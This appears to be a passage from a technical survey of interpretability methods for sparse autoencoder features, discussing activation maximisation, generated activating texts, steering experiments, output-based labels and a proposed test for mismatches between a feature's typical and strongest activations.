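A feature's top examples come from a dataset, which may not contain the inputs that would activate the feature most strongly. Researchers can also construct an input that activates the feature as strongly as possible, a method called activation maximisation, or feature visualisation when the inputs are images. The result does not depend on what a dataset contains, but it may look little like ordinary inputs, as the striped rod in the gull experiments looked little like a parent's head.

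### Searching for an image

For an image model, the search typically starts from random noise. The program computes the gradient, which is how a small change to each pixel would affect the feature's activation. It then adjusts all the pixels to increase the activation and repeats the process, often thousands of times.

An input built by search can activate a feature more strongly than any image in a dataset because the search can combine properties that rarely occur together. Suppose five properties each add to a feature's activation, and each occurs independently in one input in 1,000. A dataset of 10 million inputs would contain about 100 with two of the properties and probably none with three. A search that adds one property at a time can produce an input with all five.

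*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied the technique to a model that predicts activity across the human cortex, searching for still images that maximise the predicted activity in each of seven visual regions. One was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. To keep the images specific to a region, the objective subtracted the average predicted activity in the rest of the cortex.

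| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image scored about four times as high as the photograph of a face, and Bladon and Bent call this a super-stimulus effect. They used only one photograph, and another face might score much higher. The ratio also depends on the zero point, which on this scale is average activity. If the score for random noise is used as zero instead, the ratio is 3.6. All of these scores are a model's predictions, and Bladon and Bent did not show the images to people.

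The optimised images for this region still contained eyes, noses and jaws, so anyone using them to label the region would probably have correctly written "faces". An input can therefore be a super-stimulus without producing a wrong label. The results for the region that responds to places and buildings were less clear. All five of its optimised images showed parallel straight lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret as scenes. The model may ordinarily recognise places partly by such lines, or the search may have found a shortcut, and the images alone are not enough to tell which.

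The image with the highest predicted activity was also not clearly the most face-like, so Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by eye. That works for a region already known to respond to faces, but with an unknown SAE feature, the researcher would have to choose images by guessing what the feature means.

### Whether the network processes such images normally

Even an image that suggests the right label may activate the unit in a different way from natural images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), using the last layer of the image classifier Inception-V1, where each unit stands for a known class such as "cat". If the optimised image for "cat" works the way cat photographs do, it should activate similar units in the earlier layers.

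Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0 for similarity to photographs of the same class, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class. In those layers, a cat photograph was about as similar to a pizza photograph as to the optimised cat image. The similarity rose only in the last third.

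Some of this difference is harmless. Geirhos and colleagues accept that optimised images can differ from photographs in low-level properties such as edges and textures, as a drawing of a cat might. They object that the difference persists into layers that respond to parts of objects. An optimised image may therefore show what a unit detects but be a poor guide to how the network detects it in a photograph.

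They also showed that a unit's optimised image need not have anything to do with its ordinary activations. They added a few units to the network, one of which distinguished photographs from synthetic images. The altered output unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image could show a doughnut. Altering the whole last layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this circuit.

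A theorem in the same paper states the limit more generally. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a function f its lowest and highest values, and what those values are. Whatever rule they use to predict the rest of the function, some other function f′ has exactly the same extremes and satisfies

largest prediction error on f′ ≥ ½ (highest value − lowest value)

Always guessing the midpoint does no worse than this. The theorem holds even if f and f′ must both be neural networks. It rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that trained networks usually behave as badly as f′. The argument does not depend on the method used to find the maximum, so it should also apply to the strongest example in a dataset. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always together with dataset examples.

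### Searching for a text

Text is harder to optimise than images because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's shade can. Researchers get around this by using the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the activation, then running the model on some of them and keeping the best. Without other constraints, the search usually produces gibberish.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a reward for fluency. For a text t of n tokens, their method maximises

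L(t) = f(t) + (λ/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

where f(t) is the activation and p is the probability that a language model gives each token. At λ = 0 only the activation counts, and larger values favour more natural text. No single λ suits every feature, so the method develops eight texts at once, each with its own λ, and the researcher chooses among the results.

One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to "i.e." and to "for example". It responds even more strongly to combinations found by optimising text, such as "i.e. for example", which hardly anyone writes. At the same level of fluency, the optimised texts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the strongest in 500 million tokens of ordinary text. The best optimised texts reached about 10 units.

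The optimised texts are exaggerated, but the label "phrases that introduce examples" describes them well. The label fails for weaker activations. Thompson and colleagues report that many unrelated texts activate the neuron at levels of up to 5, a problem that an even stronger example would not have revealed. They warn that optimised texts can mislead when they do not represent a neuron's typical behaviour.

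The advantage of optimised text over ordinary text also depends on how strange the optimised text is allowed to be. Thompson and colleagues tested random directions in the model's state, keeping only optimised texts that were about as predictable as ordinary writing. Under that limit, the best examples from 100 million tokens of real text matched the directions slightly more strongly than the optimised texts did.

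That study covered neurons and random directions. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) extended the task to SAE features, with a benchmark of 205 features that differ in how often they fire, how many different words activate them and how much of a text they respond to. A method's score on each feature is the strongest activation it produces with a text whose fluency falls within a set range. The range excludes gibberish, and it also excludes very predictable texts because they often just repeat a word.

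Graham and colleagues also developed two ways to make the texts more natural. One periodically uses a language model to rewrite the best candidates. The other keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second model fill in the rest.

Fluent inputs can still rely on shortcuts. Another of the benchmark's tasks was to edit a story so that experts would find a healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search inserted "fever headache", which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. Graham and colleagues point out that a shortcut can be informative, for example when it shows that a feature for a concept responds strongly to a mere word. But it does not show how much of the feature's ordinary activity comes from that word.

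Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, question whether fluency matters for this purpose. Their method builds several groups of promising texts from words the model considers likely, then improves them by replacing tokens. On 486 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, it reached higher activations than the standard gradient search in 70 percent of cases.

Three raters then scored optimised texts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the feature's top examples). Adding a fluency penalty to the standard search did not significantly change the ratings. Texts that activated a feature more strongly tended to be easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.65), and the vast majority of those that exceeded the dataset's maximum activation were interpretable.

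This is good evidence that optimisation usually finds the same pattern as the top examples, even in text that no one would write. But the raters compared the optimised texts with the strongest activations in the dataset, so their scores are not evidence about the core. If a feature's top examples were atypical, the raters would have given a 5 to an optimised text that was atypical in the same way.

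### Texts that exceed the recorded maximum

*SAEExplainer* trains a language model to label features, using activation as the reward. The model proposes several labels for a feature, and a second model writes texts from each one. A label's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts reaches.

One resulting label describes references to the Dart programming language, including its core library, a particular file, and the terms "Zone", "async" and "Future". A text written from the label packed nearly all of these into one sentence and activated the feature at 135.5, compared with a recorded maximum of 80.6 on Neuronpedia. Another feature's label was film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles activated that feature at 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0. Texts written from competing labels did not activate either feature. *SAEExplainer*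 presents these higher activations as confirmation of the method.

The zero activations count against the competing labels, although one text per label is a small test. Exceeding the maximum is weaker support for the new labels. It shows that they name something that drives the feature, but a text that crowds several triggers into one sentence would exceed the maximum even if ordinary text contains only one of them. Texts written from a label that fits the core should mostly look like ordinary cases and produce ordinary activations, so an activation far above the maximum is, if anything, a sign that the text is exaggerated.

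The scoring rule makes this problem worse, because a label that names a single powerful trigger can get full marks. If a feature's trigger is rare, the recorded maximum is also easy to reach, because the website's sample may contain few good examples of that trigger.

### Training a model to write activating text

Running a new search for every feature is slow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead trained one language model to write activating text for any direction it receives. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel. It began as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the model whose features they wanted to interpret. They supply a direction by adding it to the metamodel's internal state at a placeholder token.

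For a direction v and a generated text x, the score is

s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the state of the original, unmodified model at token t. Anyone can check the score by running that model on the text, which is an advantage over methods that only describe a direction in words.

Training had two stages. The first used 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Half paired a state from ordinary web text with the words that produced it, and half paired an SAE feature's direction with the feature's top examples. In the second stage, the generator wrote eight texts for each direction, and reinforcement learning rewarded those with a high cosine similarity to the direction. A small penalty discouraged long texts, but nothing rewarded variety.

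Because its reward is a cosine, the generator should exaggerate less than a search that maximises the SAE activation itself. Unlike the activation, the cosine ignores the length of the state. In the invented example of contracts and archaic wording, the ordinary contract would score higher than the parody. A massive activation that was poorly aligned with the feature would also score low. However, the cosine does not protect against a direction that mixes two concepts.

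De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the generator on 512 features from an SAE that was not used to train it. They drew equal numbers of features from four frequency groups, ranging from the rarest to the most frequent. They compared how strongly the generated texts activated each feature with that feature's highest activation on 10 million tokens of web text.

| Best of | Activates the feature | Exceeds the corpus peak |
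|---|---|---|
| 1 text | 83% | 14% |
| 8 texts | 89% | 31% |
| 64 texts | 94% | 46% |

For 30 percent of features, the expected highest activation among eight texts built to maximise the feature exceeded its peak in the corpus of real text. A larger corpus would have higher peaks, which would reduce this share.

Most failures were among rare features. With eight texts per feature, the generator activated 62 percent of the rarest quarter of features and 97 or 98 percent of each of the other quarters. In a separate sample of about 2,000 features, it failed on 38 percent of those tied to a template and 25 percent of those tied to lists or tables, but only 1.6 percent of those tied to a topic. Another language model, which saw 16 corpus passages for each feature instead of the feature's direction, activated 95 percent of features with eight texts, so suitable text exists for many of the features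 the generator missed. A feature's direction apparently gives little information about the kind of document in which the feature fires.

The generated texts can still convey the gist of a direction well. For each of 334 known concepts, De Schamphelaere and colleagues built a direction by subtracting the average state on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. A judge shown eight generated texts picked the right concept from ten candidates 96 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent when shown the best matches from the corpus.

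Irrelevant content in the generated texts can cause errors. For the concept "structured lists", all 64 generated texts were lists, but their items were political, and the judge chose a label based on the political content.

### Labels from generated text

Picking one concept out of ten is much easier than predicting when a feature fires. To test the harder task, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label each of the 512 features from either the 16 corpus passages that activated it most strongly or the top 16 of 64 generated texts. The same model then used each label to predict which of 40 new corpus passages activated the feature. Twenty of these passages activated it, at strengths spread across its range. Ten did not activate it at all, and ten came close but stayed below the threshold.

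| Texts used to write the label | Activating passages recognised | Other passages rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest corpus passages | 71% | 91% | 0.810 |
| Strongest generated texts | 38% | 99% | 0.680 |
| Generated texts chosen for different wording | 40% | 98% | 0.694 |
| Generated texts chosen for different internal states | 40% | 98% | 0.690 |

Labels from generated text were narrow. They missed most of the activating passages but wrongly accepted only about one in 70 of the others, compared with one in 11 for labels from corpus text. Claude refused to label 56 features from generated text and only 6 from corpus text, but the accuracy gap was still 13 points on the features that had both labels.

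This narrowness is clear in one feature, whose strongest generated texts were nearly identical sentences about an analysis that identified dozens of known compounds. The resulting label described that template and had an accuracy of 0.62. The corpus passages concerned genes, drugs and other findings, and produced the label "verbs of scientific discovery", which had an accuracy of 0.88.

Generated texts can also lead to a better label than corpus passages do. Another feature fires on the word "perpetuate", which appears in its top corpus passages mostly in connection with stereotypes and other social harms. The label based on these passages mentioned that context and scored 0.72, while the label based on generated texts, where the word appeared in connection with earthquakes, scored 0.88. De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose this feature from among the generator's best results, so it is not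 typical.

They attribute the gap mainly to a lack of variety. The reward is highest for the single best-aligned text, so it does not push the generator to show a feature's other uses. The generated texts scored 2.2 on a measure of how many distinct meanings a set of eight texts contains, while the top corpus passages scored 2.9. The generated texts were also less similar than the top passages to the feature's next-strongest corpus passages, ranked 9th to 32nd.

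Choosing the 16 most different texts from the 64 generated raised the share of recognised passages by only two or three percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that the researchers had picked the wrong 16, but a lack of variety could still be the explanation. All 64 texts may illustrate the same use of the feature, in which case no selection from them could reveal its other uses. Testing this would require a generator trained to produce varied texts.

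Other differences between the two sets of texts may contribute. The corpus passages gave Claude almost twice as much text per feature, about 1,020 tokens against 545. With labels based on another system's outputs, just 37 percent of activating passages were recognised, even though those outputs were about a quarter longer in total than the generated texts. However, they describe a direction instead of illustrating it, so they are a poor control for length. The test passages also came from web text, as the corpus passages did, which De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge favours the corpus. They did not run the reverse test, with generated texts as the passages to recognise.

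The gap does not seem to be a difference between core and tail, because both kinds of label came from strong activations and the gap appeared at every strength. De Schamphelaere and colleagues divided each feature's range into four bands of equal width. Labels from generated text recognised fewer passages than corpus labels, by 27 points in the weakest band, 37 and 34 in the middle two, and 29 in the strongest. If the generated texts had captured the tail well and only the core badly, the gap should have nearly closed in the strongest band. The generated texts seem to have captured one part of what activates the feature strongly, along with weaker cases of the same kind.

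The results also give little reason to suspect shift in most features. If the generated texts were unrelated to a feature's ordinary activations, labels based on them should match activating passages about as often as other passages. Labels assigned to the wrong features behaved this way, matching 7 percent of activating passages and 6 percent of the others. Labels from generated text matched 38 percent of activating passages and 1 percent of the others, so on average they describe a real part of what the feature responds to.

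An average of this kind could hide a few features with shift. Low recognition for a single feature would not show that it has shift, because a poor or very specific label gives the same result. The feature's ordinary activations would also have to share a concept that the strongest inputs lack. Even then, the feature's tail consists of real inputs, not generated texts. A generator might produce exaggerated texts for a feature whose strongest activations in real text are entirely typical.

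## Whether weak or strong activations matter more to the model's output

One argument for labelling features from their top examples is that strong activations affect the model's output most. Bricken and colleagues make this argument about their one-layer model, and Templeton and colleagues make it about Claude 3 Sonnet. If they are right, a label that fits only the strong activations is wrong only about activations that have little effect on the output.

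### The argument from linearity

The argument is strongest for the one-layer model that contains the Arabic-script feature. The SAE there reads the model's only layer of neurons, so a feature reaches the output through a few fixed steps. A feature with activation a and decoder direction d changes the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities, by roughly

Δ = (a/s) U W d

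where W carries the neurons' values into the model's final state, U turns that state into one score per token, and s is the factor by which the model normalises the state. If s stays about the same, doubling the activation doubles the change.

Bricken and colleagues checked this by setting the Arabic feature to zero on real text. They show examples at two activation levels, one about half the other. At both levels, the feature helped the model predict Arabic tokens, and its effect was larger at the higher level.

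In a larger model, later layers can transform a feature's output, but Bricken and colleagues expect the claim to hold there too, because many paths through a model are linear and features may be linear at each layer. It must also hold for small enough activations, since a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. However, they admit they have no conclusive argument for larger models.

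### Effect per occurrence and total effect

A single strong activation can affect the model's output more than a single weak one, but weak activations can have more effect in total because they are much more common. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, with the activations below.

| Activation | Firings | Share of summed activation | Share of summed squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 70.9% | 33.2% |
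| 3 | 90 | 21.3% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 7.9% | 36.9% |

Summed activation is the right measure when each unit of activation has the same effect in the same direction. For example, it can measure the total that a feature adds to the scores of Arabic tokens. The expected-value plot uses this weighting.

Squared activation suits measures that depend on the size of a change but not its direction. Removing a feature with activation a from the SAE's reconstruction raises the squared error by a² times the squared length of the feature's decoder direction d, provided the remaining error is unrelated to the feature. Squared activation also suits the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and cannot be negative, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change.

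One firing at 10 outweighs one firing at 1 by a factor of 10 under the first measure and 100 under the second. But the top 1 percent of firings contributes more in total than the weakest 900 only under the second measure, and only slightly more.

Neither measure works well for large changes in probability, even if the logits respond linearly to activation. Suppose each unit of activation adds 1 to a token's logit. If the token starts at a probability of 50 percent, activations of 1, 3 and 10 raise it to 73, 95 and nearly 100 percent. The weakest 900 firings then account for 82 percent of the total probability gained, and the strongest ten for 2 percent. If the token starts at one in a million, an activation of 1 barely changes its probability, while an activation of 10 raises it to about 2 percent. The strongest ten firings then account for 98 percent of the gain. Which activations matter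 more therefore depends partly on the token's starting probability.

### Removing features at their natural strength

For one firing of a feature, a first estimate of its effect on an output F is

effect ≈ a (d · ∇F)

where the gradient ∇F measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the model's state at that point. Researchers call this estimate the attribution. The sensitivity varies with the context, so a weak activation can have a larger effect than a strong one.

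Templeton and colleagues compared features' activations and attributions with the effects of setting the features to zero on two prompts. Across the active features, the effects had a correlation of 0.81 with attributions but only 0.12 with activations. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", although 69 features were more active on the prompt. These results show that activation is a poor guide to which features matter on a prompt. But they compare different features, each with its own direction, so a single feature's strong firings could still have more effect than its weak ones.

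In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing one feature barely changed this probability. Removing another raised it to 0.403, even though it changed the model's state only a quarter as much. The researchers chose this example after their main analysis to illustrate the difference between the size of a change to the model's state and its effect on the output. In their broader test on four models, estimates based on each prompt's own gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of the removals that had one.

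They also split the average effect of removing a feature into two parts:

average effect ≈ −Σ mean(a) · mean(g) − Σ cov(a, g)

Here g is the output's sensitivity along the feature's direction, and the sums run over token positions. The first part is the value expected from the feature's average activation. The second part is a covariance, which depends on whether the feature is more active where the output is more sensitive. For a substantial share of the features, the second part was larger than the first. This does not settle whether strong or weak activations matter more, because a rarely active feature can have a large covariance if the output is unusually sensitive wherever the feature fires, whether weakly or strongly.

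*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) provides better evidence that weak activations matter. It pairs features tied to a single token with random features of similar activation at the same positions. Removing the single-token features lowered the model's score for the relevant token more than removing the random ones. The consistency of this difference, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (every pair differs in the same direction), was 0.27 to 0.43 in the quarter of pairs with the weakest activations and 0.69 to 0.83 in the quarter with the strongest.

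Weak activations in this test were therefore not just noise, though strong ones had a clearer effect. But the quarters come from ranking pairs across many features, so an activation that counts as weak here may be typical for its feature. The control features had almost no effect on the token's score, even at matching strength. This also suggests that an activation's size is a poor guide to its effect unless the feature's direction matters to the output being measured.

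### Steering beyond the natural range

Steering tests a feature's effect by adding to it instead of removing it. Templeton and colleagues split the model's state into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error. They set one feature to a chosen value in the reconstruction at every token, left the error unchanged, and ran the rest of the model.

Templeton and colleagues made the model identify as the Golden Gate Bridge by setting the feature for the bridge to ten times its maximum activation. When they set the transit feature to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. They had labelled both features from the inputs that activate them, and the steering prompts did not activate either one. The results are therefore good evidence that each feature's direction pushes the model towards the labelled concept.

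Whether extreme steering reveals a feature's effect at ordinary activations depends on the later layers. In the invented example above, ten times the maximum is 79 times the feature's average activation when it fires. The decoder writes the same direction at every strength, so if later layers were linear, extreme steering would magnify the ordinary effect. If they are not linear, the feature might have no effect below some threshold, or its effect at weak activations might disappear at higher strengths. Extreme steering alone cannot distinguish these cases.

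Templeton and colleagues report that they usually had to steer a feature outside its observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature normally fires alongside several related ones, whereas steering changes only one. If so, the bridge feature's ordinary effect depends on the features that fire with it. When they set a feature to around 100 times its maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

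Bricken and colleagues steered the Arabic feature only as high as its maximum observed value. They did this on a prompt of counting numbers and sampled continuations to confirm that the feature promotes Arabic script. But the experiment used the one-layer model, where the linear argument already applies.

Setting a feature to a fixed value also affects weak and strong activations differently. A value of 3 raises an activation of 1 but lowers an activation of 10. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) avoids this by adding the same small amount in every context. *CorrSteer* (2025) stays closer to natural activation strengths by adding each feature at its average activation on examples where the model succeeded at the task.

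### How the effect changes with strength

Guo and colleagues tested how far the linear estimate holds in larger models. They steered GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition, and measured the log-probability of the answer. The estimate was almost exact for small steps. It had the right sign for nearly all features when the step equaled the feature's maximum observed activation. At five times that maximum, the error was more than half the size of the estimate for most features.

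This supports extending the linear argument to roughly the range in which features naturally fire, and suggests that steering at ten times the maximum is a poor guide to that range. However, Guo and colleagues averaged the effects of positive and negative steps, which can hide saturation. Suppose adding x times the maximum changes the output by x − 0.5x². At the maximum, the change is 0.5, half the linear estimate of 1. A negative step of the same size changes the output by −1.5. Half the difference between the two changes is 1, which matches the linear estimate. Natural activations are never negative, so a test with only positive steps would be more informative.

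The kind of effect can also change with steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered features of small chat models at several strengths. The table shows how often two features of Qwen3-1.7B produced a given kind of text. The first is labeled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings", and the second is labeled "humans creating art".

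| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers, when steering the first feature | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Philosophical vocabulary, when steering the second feature | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

The second feature behaves much as the linear argument predicts, up to a ceiling. The first, a disclaimer feature, does not, because disclaimers eventually became rarer as more of it was added. At +500 the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. But only 12 of 96 responses at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so much of the change may come from the model breaking down. A third feature showed a similar rise and fall, and 89 percent of the responses with it at +1000 were word loops or gibberish.

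The clearest qualitative change came from a disclaimer feature in Gemma-2-2B. When the researchers subtracted 200 times the feature's direction, the share of responses with disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 percent, and the share using a collective "we" rose from 6 to 100 percent. The text remained as varied as normal. However, where the feature's activation was below 200, this left a negative amount of the feature, which the SAE itself never produces.

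These experiments therefore show that a feature's direction can have more than one effect, but not that the feature's weak and strong natural activations have different effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scaled their steps to the length of the model's state, not to each feature's usual activations. They also screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no further coherent change. They think this is because the text had already degenerated at the strengths where the style changed, so the result is not evidence that such changes are rare.

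Another of their experiments addresses the concern that a concept may be spread over several features. They subtracted three related Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder. At −500, suppressing any one of them left recipes and other unrelated tasks intact, but when they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 responses contained meaningless codes in place of content. When they suppressed other sets of three features, with a combined change of about the same size, none of 360 responses did. Removing features one at a time can therefore underestimate their combined effect. The same could be true of weak activations, but the experiment used large steps and did not test them.

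Features also differ in how strongly they must be steered to change the model's output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering a feature whose decoder direction has many close neighbours made the model cross a threshold for refusing requests at a much lower strength than steering an isolated feature did, possibly because it also pushes along the neighbouring directions. Using the same activation cutoff for every feature would therefore not separate important activations from unimportant ones.

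In *Beyond Interpretability*, strengthening image features improved classification only within a limited range of steering strengths. Accuracy fell beyond that range, probably because steering distorted the image's representation.

### Labels based on a feature's output

If a feature matters because of its effect on the output, researchers can label that effect directly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to do this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

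- VocabProj multiplies the feature's normalised decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final state into logits. A language model writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
- TokenChange sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' logits change most on average. A language model writes a label from those tokens.

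They compared these labels with labels based mainly on top examples. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one generated while steering the feature and two while steering other features. The label passed if the judge matched it to the right set, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

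For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, 49 percent of labels from top examples passed the output test, compared with 57 percent for VocabProj and 55 percent for TokenChange. Labels from top examples did better on the input test. Giving the labelling model both the top examples and the VocabProj tokens raised the pass rate on the input test from about 57 to 67 percent. The token lists therefore contain some information about what activates a feature that is missing from the top examples.

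Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using labels that passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For another 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label. For 23 more, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. One of these features fired on political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. The labels for the remaining 13 features had no clear relation.

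Narrowing would produce this last group. But a list of single tokens has no context, so it may suggest a broader concept than the feature represents. Checking whether the broader label fits the feature's weaker activations would help decide between these explanations.

VocabProj uses only the decoder direction, so it does not depend on activation strength. Atypical top examples therefore don't affect it, but it cannot show whether weak and strong activations have different effects. It also skips the layers between the SAE and the output, and its labels passed the output test less often in early layers.

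Paulo and colleagues measure output labels differently. Their intervention score for a label z is

S = average[log p(z | steered text)] − average[log p(z | normal text)]

where p is the probability that a language model gives to the label after reading the text. A high score means that steering makes the label much easier to guess. A strong enough push makes almost any feature easy to label, by forcing the model to produce the same words each time. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed KL divergence between the steered and normal outputs.

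In Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores for labels based on inputs, so some features that are hard to describe by what activates them are easier to describe by what they do. One of them makes the model write words about reputation, but its input label had a detection score of only 0.6. Such features are hard to label from inputs whether the examples come from the core or the tail.

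Fixing the KL divergence makes features comparable, but it does not keep them at their natural strengths. A feature whose direction has little effect on the output needs a larger intervention to reach the same divergence, possibly one far above its maximum natural activation. A feature can therefore have a high intervention score even if its ordinary activations barely affect the output.

The same approach works for images, where it can correct some mistakes in labels based on top examples. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave a model a blank white image, added one feature to its image encoder, and asked the model to describe the image. The label based on one feature's top images was "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". When steered with that feature, the model described dense, thin branches with small berries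 and did not mention a bird.

Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' scores differed most. When heatmaps marked the active regions of the top images, 125 labels named an animal where the feature represented the background. When the inactive regions were hidden instead, this happened for only 23 features in Gemma 3 and 19 in a second model, InternVL3. Most of these errors therefore came from showing the labelling model too much of each image, rather than from choosing atypical images.

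Labels from steering alone did worse than labels from top images on most measures. The best labels came from combining the two methods, by adding the feature while the model processed the feature's top images. For features in Gemma 3, Ferrando and colleagues generated new images from each label and measured how reliably these activated the feature more than random images did. With heatmaps, the combined labels scored 0.84, compared with 0.79 for top images alone and 0.68 for steering alone, where 0.5 is chance.

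## How to test a feature for a core-tail mismatch

Researchers have no standard test for a core-tail mismatch. The procedure below is unpublished, but most of it comes from published methods for labelling features and scoring labels.

1. Record the feature's activations on text that represents its ordinary use, leaving out duplicates and special tokens.
2. Fix the core and the tail before reading any examples. The figures below assume a core from the 10th to the 90th percentile of non-zero activations and a tail of the top 1 percent.
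3. Divide each band's texts at random into a labelling set and a test set.
4. Have a language model write one label from the core's labelling set and another from the tail's.
5. Score both labels on both test sets, mixed with closely related texts on which the feature does not fire.

If both labels work well on both bands, the feature has no mismatch, however different the labels sound.

### Preparing the activations

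The test should keep the start-of-text token in the model's input and discard only the activation at its position. Chen could reproduce the public activations of a GPT-2 SAE only with that token present. Without it, the first real word takes on the very large hidden state that the token would have had, and an SAE trained with the token in place encodes that word incorrectly.

Filtering out states with very large norms later in the text would hide a tail full of massive activations, which is a finding in itself. Running the test with and without those tokens shows whether they account for the mismatch.

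If copies of one web page fall into both the labelling set and the test set, a label that describes the page scores well without describing the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* measures overlap as the longest run of tokens that two texts share, counting back from the activating token. Later tokens don't matter because they cannot affect the activation. It found that about 3.7 percent of pairs of activating examples shared five tokens or more. To remove duplicates, a researcher could keep one text from each such pair and then recalculate the percentiles.

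A single text can also contain activations from both bands. A passage about the Space Shuttle may activate a feature strongly on "shuttle" and weakly on the words around it. Those weak activations would bring tail-like text into the core. Excluding any core excerpt that also contains a tail activation prevents this.

### Scoring two labels on two bands

The usual scoring sets contain too little of the core to test for a mismatch. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, scores a label on 14 sequences: the feature's two strongest, two from a draw weighted by activation strength, and ten random ones. A label that fits only the two strongest is right on 12 of the 14, or 86 percent, even if it fits nothing else that activates the feature.

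Plain accuracy also favors broad labels, as did the equal mix of active and inactive texts in Paulo et al. Holding the false-positive rate constant makes the comparison fairer. The scoring model rates how well each text fits the label, and the researcher sets the cutoff so that 5 percent of the inactive texts score above it. Recall is then the share of activating texts above the cutoff. A meaningless label would have a recall of about 0.05 on either band.

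The recall figures below are invented.

| Case | Tail label on tail | Tail label on core | Core label on tail | Core label on core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shift | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Noise | 0.95 | 0.10 | Not informative | 0.10 at most, for any core label |

The tail label alone cannot distinguish these three cases, because in each one it fits the tail and fails on most of the core. Testing the core label on the tail separates narrowing, where the label fits the tail, from shift, where it misses most of the tail. If no label fits the core, the weak activations may have nothing in common.

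Real features will often fall between the rows. Suppose a core label scores 0.85 on the core and 0.60 on the tail. That would happen if about two thirds of the tail were ordinary cases, judged to match the label as often as core texts are, and the rest were unrelated texts, judged to match no more often than inactive texts are. The tail texts to read are then the ones judged not to match.

The noise result is the least secure, because a low score for the core label may only mean that the labelling model overlooked the common concept. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes software for distinguishing a noisy feature from a label that missed the concept. The software collects three independently written labels per feature and three scores for each label, and treats agreement among them as a sign of reliability. A person then reads the examples and assigns a cause. "Noisy activation"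 means the examples have no coherent pattern, which is a fault of the SAE. "Missed syntax" and "missed context" mean a pattern exists but the labels left it out. The buffer-feature label that left out "Buffy" would count as missed syntax.

Agreement between labels can be misleading, because three labelling models that read the same top examples will probably produce the same narrow label. For the core-tail test, each repeated label needs to be based on a fresh sample of examples from its band.

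### Choosing closely related negatives

Random inactive text makes poor negatives because the scoring model can reject it too easily. For the invented feature that fires on apologies and has a tail of corrupted pages repeating "sorry", good negatives would include letters of complaint, pages that repeat some other word, and phrases such as "a sorry state of affairs". Those phrases matter most because they show whether the scoring model accepts any text containing "sorry". A model that did so would count the corrupted pages as apologies, and the shift would look like narrowing.

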